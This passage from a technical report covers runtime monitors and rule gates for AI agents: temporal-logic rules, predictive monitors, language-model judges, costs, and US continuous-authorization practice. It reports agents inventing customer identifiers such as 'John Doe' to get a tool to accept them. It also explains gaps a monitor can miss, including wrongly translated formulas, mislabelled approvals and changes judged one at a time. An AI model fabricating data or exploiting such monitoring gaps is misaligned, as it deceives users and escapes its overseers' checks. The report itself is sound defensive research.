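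Elkoussy and Perez then used the same score to train a small model, Qwen3-4B. Half the training reward came from compliance, a quarter from a correct answer and a quarter from similarity to a model solution. On two workflow patterns left out of training, compliance rose from 0.63 to 0.80 and the share of correct answers from 7.7% to 46.2%. Across the full benchmark, the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1 because the trained model stopped cycling through tools without making progress.

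A trained agent needs a gate to block rule violations as much as it did before training. Even with a compliance score of 0.80, the rules it violated carried a fifth of the total weight. Training changes how often the agent tries to break a rule, so the gate should refuse fewer of its actions.

### Predicting violations

Some monitors intervene before the agent proposes a forbidden call. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, do this by sampling. At each step their system has the agent's model produce several possible continuations, checks each against the LTL rules up to three steps ahead, and counts how many break one. If the share exceeds a threshold, the system can intervene in three ways:

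- generate five candidate actions and take the one with the fewest predicted violations;
- add the part of the rule that is still unfulfilled to the agent's prompt;
- take the next action from a copy of the model whose only instruction is to follow the rules.

The tests used three simulated settings, in which agents delivered packages, cooked meals or did simple science experiments. Each method had 40 runs per setting. For every pairing of model and setting, at least one intervention reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance. The most effective intervention varied, so an owner would have to test them on their own agent.

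Sampling can miss rare violations. If 5% of an agent's possible continuations break a rule, five independent samples will contain no violations 77% of the time. A predictive monitor therefore works best when it runs before a gate rather than replacing it.

ProbGuard estimates the risk from past runs instead. It learns a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each move from one state to the next. Suppose an agent with an unapproved update asked a reviewer in 80% of past runs and installed the update at once in the rest. When it asked, it waited for the answer 95% of the time. The estimated chance that a new run stays safe is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. If the owner has set the minimum at 0.90, ProbGuard intervenes before the agent has done anything wrong.

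In simulated household tasks, ProbGuard reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% when it responded to warnings by re-prompting the agent, which still completed 80.4% as many tasks as it did without monitoring. Halting the agent instead reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.6%, but the agent completed fewer tasks. Dantas and colleagues cite the 65.37% reduction as their evidence that runtime monitoring reduces unsafe actions, and add that such monitors' guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. ProbGuard's statistical guarantee concerns how accurately it has learned the chain and, as with any learned model of an agent, no longer holds when the agent changes.

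### Language models as judges and as labellers

Alamdari and colleagues compared two ways of checking whether an agent complied with a policy. In one, a language model reads the policy and the log and judges compliance itself. In the other, a language model only labels the events at each step, and an LTL monitor checks their order. Even small labelling models, combined with the monitor, matched or outperformed much larger models that judged the log without a monitor.

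Giving the judges the correct event labels did not reliably help, so recognising events was not their main difficulty. In a separate test on artificial logs, models had to determine whether event A occurred and event B followed later. Smaller models began to fail when about ten steps separated the two, and their accuracy eventually approached chance. The leading models tested, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro, handled this rule well but declined in the same way when the rule was more complicated. Newer models may do better.

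The comparison favours the monitor in one respect. Alamdari and colleagues used the LTL formula's verdict with perfect labels as the right answer, but gave the judges the rule in English. A judge that follows the English therefore counts as wrong wherever the English and the formula differ.

The monitor's verdicts are provably correct only if the labels are correct. For R1, one false "approved" label is enough to let an unapproved change through. Code can label a tool call from its name and arguments, but a sentence such as "fine, go ahead once Maria has looked at it" has to be interpreted, and the proof doesn't cover mistakes in that interpretation.

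Detection also depends heavily on what the labels can express. The five ordering rules of Kekatos and colleagues flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records in R-Judge. Xiao and colleagues report 87.0% on the same collection, with 97.0% of their alarms correct. Their contracts can match patterns in messages and tool results as well as the order of actions. They also derived the contracts from R-Judge's list of risk types, so the result probably overstates the method's performance.

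### A well-formed rule can be wrong

Somebody has to write the formulas that all these systems enforce. Elkoussy and Perez generated theirs automatically from model solutions. A company with a long policy document doesn't have such solutions, but it could instead have a language model translate the document into formulas.

Dantas and colleagues regard this translation as the field's bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language-model translations into the Planning Domain Definition Language had the right meaning. That language describes actions by their preconditions and effects, so the figures don't transfer directly to temporal logic. The reviewers gave seven of their nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty, so further studies would probably produce substantially different numbers.

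The longer a policy is, the more likely its translation is to contain an error. Xiao and colleagues used 37 rules for their customer-service runs. If a translator gets 95% of rules right and its errors are independent, it would get all 37 right only about 15% of the time.

A wrong formula is often hard to spot because it can have correct syntax, mention the right events and produce a working monitor. The table compares three versions of R1 on five short, finished runs. The owner wants to allow only the first run.

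| Run | G(change(*c*) → F approved(*c*)) | G(change → O approved) | G(change(*c*) → O approved(*c*)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve 17, install 17 | violated | satisfied | satisfied |
| Install 17 | violated | violated | violated |
| Install 17, approve 17 | satisfied | violated | violated |
| Approve 17, install 18 | violated | satisfied | violated |
| Approve 17, withdraw the approval, install 17 | violated | satisfied | satisfied |

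The formula in the first column uses F ("eventually") where R1 needs O ("once"). It requires approval after the change instead of before it, so it rejects the one good run and accepts a change that a reviewer approved only afterwards. During a live run, a gate that blocks only definite violations would let every change through, because the formula has the same form as R2, which no finite trace can violate.

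The second column shows the short form of R1, which accepts an approval of one update as permission for another. The third shows the full form, which handles the first four runs correctly but fails on the last because "once approved" remains true after a reviewer withdraws approval. The repaired formula, G(change(*c*) → (¬withdrawn(*c*) S approved(*c*))), uses the operator S ("since") to require that the change was approved and that the approval has not been withdrawn since. Whether the full form was wrong before this repair depends on whether the owner had thought about withdrawals.

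All three formulas correctly reject an installation without any approval, which is probably the first test that anybody would write.

### Ways to check a rule

Example runs like those in the table are the most direct check, and MENTOR automates this check. One language model translates the manual into rules, and a second writes test runs from the manual and labels each as compliant or not. An ordinary program compares the labels with the rules' results and returns any mismatch to the first model, which can revise the rule or flag the label as wrong. A third model resolves the remaining disagreements.

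Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the rules and the tests is evidence but not proof. They used Claude Opus 5 to help write both, so if the model misinterprets an ambiguous sentence the same way each time, the rule and its test will agree but both be wrong. Agents complied less often when they relied on rules written with the help of weaker models.

Consistency tests detect rules that can't all hold together. Xiao and colleagues combine the contracts in their library and search for the smallest groups that contradict one another. This search would find, for example, a rule that requires at least one test restore and another that forbids all restores. It would miss two rules that require different actions immediately after a grant, because a run with no grants satisfies both. It also wouldn't find any of the faulty versions of R1, because each is compatible with R3 and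 R4.

People can catch some of these errors. Xiao and colleagues have a language model translate each finished formula back into English for a person to compare with the original, and people inspected all the libraries in their experiments. A careful reader should notice that "Every change is eventually followed by its approval" is wrong, but probably wouldn't notice that "Every change was approved at some earlier time" ignores approvals that were later withdrawn. Anand and colleagues cite studies in which even experts found temporal formulas difficult, so expert review reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

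Language models can also check their own work in stages. In *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification*, Cohen and Peled had models replace the events in a sentence with letters, translate the result into temporal logic, break the formula into its parts, and write and test the monitor's code. The models check only the later stages, so they can confirm that the code matches the formula but not that the formula matches the original sentence.

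The translation was the weak point. GPT-3.5 correctly translated 10% of 30 difficult sentences when given only a description of the operators, and a version trained on 570 examples reached 30%. Without examples, GPT-3.5 tended to mix past and future operators, the mistake shown in the first column of the table. Those models are several generations old, but this type of error is still worth testing for.

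### A more favourable result

Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write Agent-C's rules from the retail policy. With these rules in place on the ordinary retail tasks, Qwen3-8B complied in 100% of runs and completed 42.11% of tasks, the same as with human-written rules. This seems at first to conflict with a translation accuracy of 25% to 34%.

The benchmark in the review measured whether each translation had the right meaning, while Kamath and colleagues tested whether an agent behaved as well under the whole set of generated rules as under the handwritten ones. The generated rules differed from the handwritten ones and contained redundant checks, which would lower a score for exact translation but need not affect the agent. Agent-C's language also has only a few predicates, designed for rules like these, so the prompt could explain them all.

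The test was also easier to pass because it involved only one policy, one agent model and ordinary customers. A faulty rule affects the results only if a run reaches the case it gets wrong, and a cooperative customer is unlikely to attempt a refund to somebody else's account. The 100% adds little, since Agent-C's runs comply with whatever rules it enforces, even if those rules are wrong. The unchanged completion rate is better evidence, because it shows that the generated rules didn't obstruct legitimate work, but it doesn't show that they would have stopped a fraud. Establishing that would require running the generated rules against the 17 adversarial retail scenarios and judging the results by the handwritten rules.

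## What does runtime monitoring cost?

Building a monitor takes resources once, and running it takes resources at every event. A rule that takes a lot of resources to turn into a monitor may need almost none to run.

### Building a monitor and running it

The number of states in the monitor for an LTL formula can be doubly exponential in the formula's length. Suppose a formula of length 10 leads to a Büchi automaton with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. A deterministic monitor may need one state for every set of those states, or 2¹⁰²⁴ in total, far more than any computer can store. This is the worst case, but the monitor for the short form of R1 has only three states.

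Once the automaton is built, its size hardly affects the monitor's speed. For each event, the monitor uses its current state and the event to find its next state with one table lookup, however many events came before. Dantas and colleagues accordingly list an automaton monitor's overhead as constant per action.

An engineer can also avoid building the whole machine. The monitor then stores only the set of states the Büchi automaton could currently be in, and updates this set at each event. In the example, the set takes 1,024 bits, or 128 bytes, and the automaton for the formula's negation needs a similar amount. Each event takes longer to process, but the time and memory needed per event still don't grow with the length of the trace.

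Rules about the past need even less if they use only true-or-false facts. The value of a past operator depends on the current event and on the operator's own previous value:

- O *x* holds now if *x* holds now or O *x* held at the previous event.
- *x* S *y* holds now if *y* holds now, or if *x* holds now and *x* S *y* held at the previous event.

The monitor therefore needs one bit of memory per operator, however long it runs. For example, if a rule requires every change to have an approval that hasn't been withdrawn, an approval sets the bit to 1 and a withdrawal sets it to 0.

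### Rules with data and time windows

One bit is not enough when the rule has to match an approval to a particular update or payee. Basin, Krstić and colleagues, in *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective*, describe how their monitors handle such rules. Suppose every payment must go to a payee whom somebody approved within the last three days. The monitor keeps a table of payees with the time of each one's latest approval, and at each event it does the following:

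1. It deletes entries more than three days old.
2. It adds or updates any payee that somebody has just approved.
3. It reports any payment whose payee is not in the table.

With 1,000 different payees a day, the table holds about 3,000 entries. A 30-day window would need ten times as many. With no time limit, the table could keep growing, and Basin and colleagues note that the memory needed can then be proportional to the size of the entire trace so far.

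The full version of R1 has this problem because approvals never expire, so the monitor has to remember every approved update. The full version of R3 needs entries only for outstanding privileges, because the monitor can delete an entry after a revocation or a missed deadline. Letting approvals expire after a month would also limit the memory R1 needs.

Time windows can take up memory even without data values, because the monitor may have to wait for later events before it can reach a verdict on earlier ones. Two of the tools in the retrospective use less memory. Aerial can report that an event's verdict, though still unknown, will be the same as an earlier event's, so it needs to track only one of the two. Hydra reads the log at several positions at once, so it can reread old events instead of keeping them in memory, but that part of the log has to stay available.

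### What the measurements include

Ferrando measured the delay added by the gate itself on an Apple M3 Pro computer, using monitors that answered immediately. Instrumentation increased the time to run a single-step workflow from 0.22 ms to 0.92 ms, and the first monitor added another 0.41 ms. In a separate test, a guarded tool call took 0.30 ms with no monitor, 0.57 ms with one and 1.17 ms with eight. The first monitor added the most time because it brought in machinery that the others shared.

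Enforcers that evaluate real rules take longer. Hublet and colleagues' WhyEnf (2024) enforces rules written in metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL). They tested it by replaying a log of about 5,600 events that a real system recorded over 515 days. On a 2.4 GHz Intel processor, WhyEnf kept up on all six privacy rules at 51 events per second, or about a fifth of a second per logged day. The hardest rule, which allows the use of personal data only with a legal basis or valid consent, took 20 ms per step on average and 96 ms at most. WhyEnf processed about 630 events per second for two rules that only create future duties, such as deleting data within 30 days of a request.

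Tests on artificial logs show the effect of memory more directly. As the log grew from 100 steps to 25,600, the average processing time for the consent rule rose from 1.8 ms to 12 ms. For a rule requiring collected data to be deleted later, the average stayed at about 0.3 ms.

EnfGuard, a 2025 enforcement tool by Hublet and colleagues, enforced 38 of 39 test rules in real time on a desktop processor. It handled 1,000 to 14,000 events per second for simpler rules, but only 20 to 200 for many rules that required frequent calculations over past events or frequent interventions. Enforcement can be much slower than detection. On six fraud rules, EnfGuard processed 20 to 640 events per second, while MonPoly, which only detects violations, processed 5,120, the highest rate tested.

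Even the slowest of these rates is probably enough for many agents. An agent that calls a tool every five seconds produces 0.4 events per second, counting a request and a completion for each call. A monitor that handles 20 events per second could serve 50 such agents, provided their calls don't bunch together.

Figures for monitors designed for language-model agents are scarcer. Dantas and colleagues compared six enforcement systems and found a measured time only for AgentSpec, which takes milliseconds per rule. They list Agent-C's overhead as not quantified, and none of the 38 studies they examined reports how monitoring affects the duration of a whole task. Agent-C needs time for retries as well as for running its solver. According to Kamath and colleagues, an open model can regenerate a single argument, but a commercial model has to regenerate the whole call, which may well take longer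 than the solver.

A language-model judge adds a different kind of overhead, because every check is itself a model call. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured this overhead in 2,970 customer-service runs with two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the guarded versions, the same model filled three roles: a planner chose a strategy, an actor proposed a call, and a verifier accepted or rejected it. These versions used 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls as the plain agent and 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units in which models process text. Token use rose faster because each call included a longer history. The planner accounts for part of the increase, so a verifier alone would add less overhead.

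| Published figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Ferrando's gate: 1.17 ms per call with eight monitors | The monitors' own computation, network delay, concurrent calls |
| WhyEnf: 20 ms on average for the hardest rule | Network delay, the monitored system's own response time |
| EnfGuard: 20 to 14,000 events per second | Network delay, the monitored system's own response time |
| AgentSpec: milliseconds per rule | Everything except the evaluation of the rule |
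| Language-model verifier: 2.0 to 2.8 times the tokens | Time in seconds |

### A budget for 200 tool calls

If an agent makes 200 guarded tool calls during a task, with eight monitors on each, the calls take 200 × 1.17 ms = 0.23 s at the boundary by Ferrando's figures. The monitors add 0.17 s of this, and the calls would take the rest even without them.

A model call takes perhaps a second or two. In Lilienthal and Hong's messaging test, removing the model's turn between a check and an action saved about 1.6 seconds. If the agent needs one 1.6-second turn per tool call, its model runs for 320 seconds in total, and the 0.23 s at the boundary adds less than 0.1%. The table includes some delays that the 0.23 s leaves out. The network delay is an assumption, and the judge's time assumes one 1.6-second call per check.

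| Cost | Per tool call | For 200 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary with eight instant monitors | 1.17 ms | 0.23 s |
| One rule as demanding as WhyEnf's consent rule | 20 ms | 4 s |
| Network trip to a remote monitor | 50 ms | 10 s |
| Language-model judge | 1.6 s | 320 s |

A temporal monitor on the same machine therefore uses little compute compared with the agent it checks, even with fairly complicated rules. A judge that checks every call could double the task's running time.

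Ferrando's prevention guarantee requires decisions and effects to happen one at a time, which can add more delay than any of the monitors. If an installation takes 30 seconds, a gate that handles all installations in sequence can release only two per minute, however fast the monitor runs. The owner can reduce the wait by queueing only actions that could affect one another's safety. For example, restarts of two servers that back each other up must be queued, while updates to unrelated servers can usually run at the same time.

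### Blocked work and people's time

A timer at the boundary also doesn't measure the time lost to false alarms. Kekatos and colleagues' five rules raised an alarm on 29.3% of harmless runs. At that rate, with 100 harmless runs a day and five minutes to investigate each alarm, an administrator would spend nearly two and a half hours a day on false alarms. If the monitor also blocks actions, false alarms delay the agents too.

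Approvals take time even when the monitor makes no mistakes. Suppose ten of the 200 calls are production changes, and a reviewer spends two minutes on each. That takes 20 minutes of the reviewer's time, about 5,000 times as long as the 0.23 s at the boundary. The reviewer may also be asleep or in a meeting when the request arrives. Owners who want to reduce the time monitoring takes should therefore usually look at which actions need a person's approval before trying to speed up the monitor.

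### The verifier tax

Sah and colleagues coined "verifier tax" for the extra conversation and computing that checks require. Dantas and colleagues use the term for a loss of safely completed tasks, which they attribute to enforcement, but the original results don't support that claim. The table compares the plain agent with the version whose verifier knew the company's policy.

| Model and tasks | Completed, plain agent | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, plain agent | Completed safely, with verifier |
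|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Safe completion was never lower with the verifier, but it was already close to zero without it, so it could not have fallen much. The largest fall in overall completion, from 28.7% to 25.3%, is small compared with the variation between repeated runs.

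Rejections did not seem to be the main reason for failure either. The success rate was 21.3% for guarded runs with neither rejections nor tool errors, 18.7% for those with only rejections, 13.1% for those with only tool errors, and 7.7% for those with both. These groups may also have differed in how hard their tasks were.

The main problem was that agents invented identifiers, which happened in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. In one run, a customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the tool accepted it. Sah and colleagues suggest that an ordinary program should check whether each identifier appeared earlier in the session. This rule has the same form as R1, and its monitor needs only one table entry per identifier. The check would have to accept details supplied by the customer as well as those returned by tools.

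Some guards reduce task success. A language-model judge reduced it in tests by Xiao and colleagues, but a temporal monitor in the same tests hardly affected it. Kamath and colleagues report that with Agent-C, GPT-5 completed 70.6% of tasks within the rules, up from 66.1%. The loss in task success seems to depend on how often the guard is wrong and on whether the agent learns what it may do instead, so an owner has to measure it for each combination of agent and guard.

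### Instrumentation and logs

Somebody also has to write the code that connects the monitor to the agent. For an example with six guarded functions, Ferrando counted 57 lines of code to translate tool calls into the monitor's facts, 15 lines to classify them and 76 lines to connect the monitoring library. The configuration also listed 17 data fields to include and four to exclude. This is not much code, but a mistake in it can hide a violation, and the owner has to review it whenever the tools change. The 76 lines that connect the library can be reused for other rules, but the translation code may need changes for each new rule.

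Some monitors also require engineers to rewrite rules by hand. In the EnfGuard tests, MonPoly supported 31 of the 39 rules, but only after manual rewriting, which creates another opportunity for error. EnfGuard accepted all 39 as written. Choosing a more trustworthy monitor can also slow down monitoring. Basin and colleagues used a proof assistant to verify the algorithm of another monitor, VeriMon, and comparing the two tools exposed previously unknown errors in MonPoly. But VeriMon is often slower than MonPoly, so an owner might run MonPoly at the gate and use VeriMon to check its answers afterwards.

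Runtime monitoring needs storage for logs and computing time to check them. In a study with Google, Basin and colleagues checked access rules against two years of records from about 35,000 computers. The 26 billion events took only 0.4 TB when compressed, or about 15 bytes each. Checking them took more resources, with 1,000 computers working for 2 to 12 hours on each rule. The work was easy to divide because many events concerned different computers or users, so each machine could check its own part of the log.

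An agent's events can be much larger, because a tool call may contain a whole document. If each of the 200 calls carries 256 KiB of data, one task produces 50 MiB of logs, and 1,000 tasks a day produce about 50 GB. Ferrando found that writing an audit record added only about 0.08 ms to an operation, though the test didn't wait for the disk to confirm the write. Hashing a 256 KiB payload added 0.75 ms. Storing the hash instead of the payload saves nearly all the space, and the owner can still use the hash to check whether a copy kept elsewhere has changed. But a monitor can't search the hashes for passwords if the owner later writes a rule against sending them.

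## What happened when security accreditation became continuous?

In the examples so far, one owner writes the rules, runs the monitor and responds to its alarms. In a large organisation, different people do these jobs, and someone else signs the approval. The US government has tried for more than a decade to base its security approvals on continuous monitoring. Its experience is the best available evidence on whether the people who approve systems can keep up with what monitors report.

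### From three-year approvals to ongoing authorization

Before a federal agency uses an information system, a senior official must accept its risk in writing by granting an authorization to operate (ATO). Agencies follow a procedure from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called the Risk Management Framework. A team classifies the system by how sensitive its data is, then selects and implements security requirements, called controls, from a NIST catalogue of more than 1,000. An assessor checks the controls, the senior official decides whether to grant the ATO, and the team monitors the controls for as long as the system runs.

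Agencies traditionally renewed a system's authorization to operate (ATO) about every three years. According to ATARC's *Continuous Authorization to Operate Implementation Playbook* (2025), teams often have to freeze updates and patches during the ATO process to keep the paperwork accurate, unless a critical vulnerability appears, and many systems are out of date by the time they are approved.

NIST set out an alternative in 2011 in SP 800-137, its guide to continuous monitoring. In November 2013, the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-14-03, which told agencies to move from fixed reauthorization to ongoing authorization, with 2017 as the target. NIST built the idea into its Risk Management Framework in 2018, in SP 800-37 Revision 2. Under ongoing authorization, the authorizing official reviews the risk at agreed intervals and after events such as a serious incident, using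 current monitoring data instead of a new set of documents.

Practice changed much less than policy. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes from official documents, testimony and practitioners' accounts that programmes rarely achieve continuous monitoring. Officials still grant ATOs for one to three years and reassess the system when the ATO expires. Carroll blames manual work, the failure to build in automation from the start, and small staffs that handle both monitoring and new approvals. Some agencies are trying to change this. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, for example, encourages its teams to move to ongoing authorization (*System Authorization*).

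### What a continuous authorization approves

The defence department has gone further with its continuous authorization to operate (cATO). Carroll traces the idea to Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit that in 2018 obtained approval for its development pipeline, the largely automated steps that build, test and release software. The approval let Kessel Run release updates without a new authorization for each one.

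DoD's 2022 memorandum to senior leaders, *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)*, set three conditions for using this approach more widely. DoD's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria* lists the evidence for each.

| Condition | What the team must have | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | A view of all security controls, as close to real time as possible | A working dashboard, a schedule of checks, agreed alert thresholds |
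| Active cyber defence | The ability to counter attacks as they happen; scanning and patching alone are not enough | An agreement with a certified security provider, a penetration test by outsiders every year |
| Secure software supply | A pipeline that follows an approved design | A list of software components, a demonstration of each control gate |

A control gate blocks a software release until it meets set thresholds, such as having no serious known flaws. The U.S. Army's *Army Transition to Continuous Authority to Operate* (2024) includes such gates in its definition of a pipeline and calls for as much automation as possible.

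A team obtains and keeps a cATO as follows.

1. It gets an ordinary ATO with no "High" or "Very High" findings and begins monitoring the system under it.
2. Assessors examine the platform, the team's processes and its people. They review evidence, interview staff and watch demonstrations.
3. The authorizing official and the chief information security officer (CISO) of the military service or agency present the request to the department's CISO, who decides.
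4. The team releases software through the pipeline, within agreed risk limits, and officials follow the results on the dashboard.
5. If monitoring finds a problem beyond the agreed thresholds, the security provider or the assessor can start a review, after which the CISO may revoke the cATO.

A cATO has no expiry date. It lasts as long as the team maintains the required level of security, but the department can withdraw it after an incident caused by poor practice or if the department decides to accept less risk.

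A system that loses its cATO can keep operating under its underlying ATO if the previous authorizing official agrees. This resembles the Simplex architecture, with the older procedure as the trusted fallback. But months of continuous releases may have changed the system that the ATO describes, so the fallback depends on teams updating the ATO's documents as monitoring results come in, which the department requires.

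"Continuous" also covers checks made at very different intervals. In the department's examples, automated checks may run every hour, minute or second, while people check manual controls once a year. The memorandum calls for all controls to appear on one dashboard, so two controls may both show green even though one was scanned a minute ago and the other was last inspected months ago. An official relying on the dashboard needs to know how old each result is.

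### How many systems hold one, and what they gained

More than two years after the memorandum, the department had not awarded any cATOs. Perez, a MeriTalk reporter, quotes the department's CISO, David McKeown, as saying in October 2024 that three good candidates were under evaluation. Yet the Army's chief information officer, Leo Garciga, had already named two Army systems with a cATO that year, according to AFCEA, a military communications association. The accounts probably differ because the 2022 memorandum gives the decision to the department's CISO, whereas the Army's policy gives it to the Army's chief information officer.

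By March 2025 the department had more than 50 software factories, its name for teams with their own pipelines and tools. DoD's *The State of DevSecOps* (2025) describes several candidates as promising but reports that the department was still waiting for the services to nominate factories. In April 2026 the Army had four approved cATO platforms and expected approval soon for an Army-wide policy, according to Federal News Network's *DoD Modernization Exchange 2026* (2026). Adoption has been slow, even allowing for the different ways of counting.

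The best figures on speed come from one of those four platforms. Garciga says its team went from two development projects at once to 23, and that its latest delivery took about a week instead of the usual 30 to 45 days. Another platform releases code for cyber defence daily with little human review. Garciga was describing the Army's own programme and chose its most successful pipeline, so these gains don't indicate what an average team could expect.

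The government has no baseline for how long an ATO takes, so nobody can calculate an average. Carroll searched public and internal repositories and found no benchmarks for the whole process or for any stage. Programme managers count from the contract award, while authorizing officials count from when they receive a complete package. One security firm's internal survey of 20 projects found that some took up to 36 months. Claims such as "ATO in a day" usually concern programmes that already have an ATO and have paid for the automation. A cATO speeds up later releases, but a newcomer still has to complete the ordinary process first.

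Evidence on security is weaker than evidence on speed. The department reports that software factories with older forms of continuous authorization have better security and detect attacks on their software supply chain faster than traditional programmes, but it gives no figures. It doesn't require teams to measure how effective their cATO is, though it suggests comparing the number and severity of security problems in systems with and without one. Publishing the results of such comparisons would strengthen the case for cATOs more than further examples of fast delivery.

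Defenders reply, with good reason, that slow approval is itself dangerous. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died while fixes for known faults waited for an ATO. In GovCIO Media & Research's *DOD Expands DevSecOps to Accelerate Software Deployment*, an official named Lamb says that engineers can make a change for the F-35 fighter in an hour or two, but that the change then takes two years to reach operation. FedTech (2025) reports that Nicolas Chaillan, a former Air Force software chief, has become more optimistic about cATO, although some old barriers between organisations remain. Even if a cATO did not reduce the number of flaws, it could shorten the time attackers have to exploit them.

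### Whether officials act on what they receive

Monitoring reports reduce risk only if officials use them. In an audit of five military systems that ran on three commercial cloud services, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2023) found that the authorizing officials had not reviewed all the required documents. The cloud providers' authorization and monitoring records identified risks, but the officials did not consider those risks when they granted or periodically reassessed the ATOs. For all five systems, they relied on the approvals that the cloud services already held. The sample is small and predates the recent reforms.

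Workload is one likely reason for such failures. Carroll notes that an authorizing official may be responsible for hundreds of systems with only a handful of staff. An official who had 300 systems and reauthorized each one every three years would make about two decisions a week. If each system instead raised one alert a month that needed the official's judgement, the official would make about 70 a week. Continuous monitoring therefore helps an overloaded official only if software or other staff can settle most of the alerts. The cATO procedure is meant to achieve this by setting thresholds in advance and having the security provider respond first.

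Technical expertise is also scarce. Assessors often know the approval procedure better than the technology, and Carroll describes some who demanded documents about physical hardware from teams whose systems ran in the cloud. Such assessors can approve a familiar-looking package more easily than an unusual one, regardless of how secure the systems are. A dashboard could lead to the same problem if officials learn to look for green marks without knowing which checks produced them.

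Monitoring can create risks of its own. Carroll reports disputes over security centres that ask for administrative access to applications they don't fully understand. With that access, a centre could accidentally cause the kind of outage it is supposed to prevent.

Some problems arise before monitoring begins. According to Carroll, a 2021 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that three of five weapon programmes had signed contracts without specific cybersecurity requirements. A contractor who never agreed to supply monitoring data may charge extra for it later. Officials also have little incentive to decide quickly, because the law holds them responsible for preventing breaches but traditionally not for delays. Congress began to change this in the defence authorization act for 2026, which sets deadlines for ATO decisions and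 requires written reasons when officials miss them.

In September 2025 the department announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct with ten principles, including automation, continuous monitoring and a focus on the most critical controls. Carroll calls it the broadest reform so far but considers it too recent to judge. It seems to suit cloud applications on approved platforms best and to offer less to commercial products not designed for government rules.

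### FedRAMP replaces permission with notice

FedRAMP is the federal programme that assesses a cloud service once so that many agencies can use it. Its older approach, Rev5, relies on long security plans and annual assessments. The newer one, 20x, began as a pilot in 2025 and uses automated evidence. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced the end of the pilot stage in June 2026 and set June 2027 as the end date for new Rev5 applications.

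The rule change most relevant to agents is in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), which requires notice instead of advance approval for most significant changes. Under the earlier rules, a provider had to ask the responsible agency official to approve each significant change in advance, and the agency could suspend or revoke the authorization of a provider that failed to ask, according to Mondaq's *FedRAMP 20x Update on Significant Change Process and Assessment Scope Standards*.

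| Kind of change | Examples | Provider's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary patches, firewall rule updates, new access tokens | Record how it classified the change; no notice |
| Adaptive | A larger feature update, a new model in an approved AI service | Give notice within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | A new critical supplier, an AI feature that affects federal data in a new way | Give notice 30 and 10 business days before starting, and within 5 after finishing and after verification |
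| Change of certification class | A move to a higher security level | Undergo a new assessment |

In an emergency, the provider can make the change and supply the notices afterwards. FedRAMP can still require a provider under a corrective action plan to get approval in advance.

These duties have the same form as the rules for the operations agent. Leaving emergencies aside, and counting in business days, two of them are:

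- G(start(*c*) → O[30 days or more] notified(*c*)), for every transformative change *c*;
- G(finish(*c*) → F[0, 10 days] notified(*c*)), for every adaptive change *c*.

The first resembles R1, with a notice instead of an approval, and the second resembles R3. Both are safety properties, so a monitor with access to the dates could detect every violation. It could not determine whether the provider had categorized a change correctly, because that depends on factors such as whether the change brings significant new security risks. The provider makes this judgement itself and must keep a record that FedRAMP can inspect.

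A FedRAMP 20x provider reports on Key Security Indicators instead of describing every control in prose. One indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) is that the provider automatically tests changes throughout deployment. In the second pilot phase, according to Amazon Web Services, providers had to automate the validation of at least 70% of the indicators and could rely on documented processes for the rest.

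The pilot rules in FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* required providers to check machine-based resources every seven or three days, depending on the security level, and everything else every three months. FedRAMP defines this validation as checking that resources operate securely according to the provider's own goals for meeting each indicator. A provider with weak goals could therefore keep passing its own checks, so an assessor has to judge the goals as well as the results.

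People remained the bottleneck even when machines produced the evidence. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* counts 26 complete submissions between May and August 2025, and FedRAMP finished reviewing 13 of them during the phase. Unexpectedly high interest delayed the reviews, and a government shutdown made the delay worse. In the second phase, FedRAMP (2026) received 14 qualifying submissions. It granted the first authorizations on 6 March 2026 and six more by 27 April. Carroll notes that FedRAMP considers hiring and keeping enough staff its greatest risk.

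Agencies will receive more reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) lists quarterly certification reports and, for some security incidents, a notification deadline as short as 15 minutes. FedRAMP also reminds agencies that they must still do their own continuous monitoring. An agency that ignored a cloud provider's annual records, as the officials in the 2023 audit did, will not become safer merely by receiving records four times a year.

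### AI agents under the same authorizations

An ATO covers a system for a particular mission, including the people and processes around it, and an agent falls under the ATO of the system it belongs to. US bodies have mostly adapted this arrangement to AI instead of creating a separate approval. In August 2025, NIST proposed a series of control overlays for AI systems, with separate ones for single agents and for several agents working together. An overlay selects controls from the existing catalogue and adjusts them to one kind of system, so authorizing officials can use it within an ordinary ATO. The defence department's online cybersecurity library also lists a guide to tailoring risk management for AI.

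FedRAMP's change rules already affect agents. Adding a model to an approved AI service is normally an adaptive change, as long as it exposes no federal data to new services. An agency whose operations agent runs on that service may therefore use a new model for two weeks before it receives notice of the change.

The rules also assess changes one at a time. If a cloud provider ran the operations agent described at the start, the agent's patches and firewall updates would usually count as routine and need no notice, even if together they created a way to access customer data.

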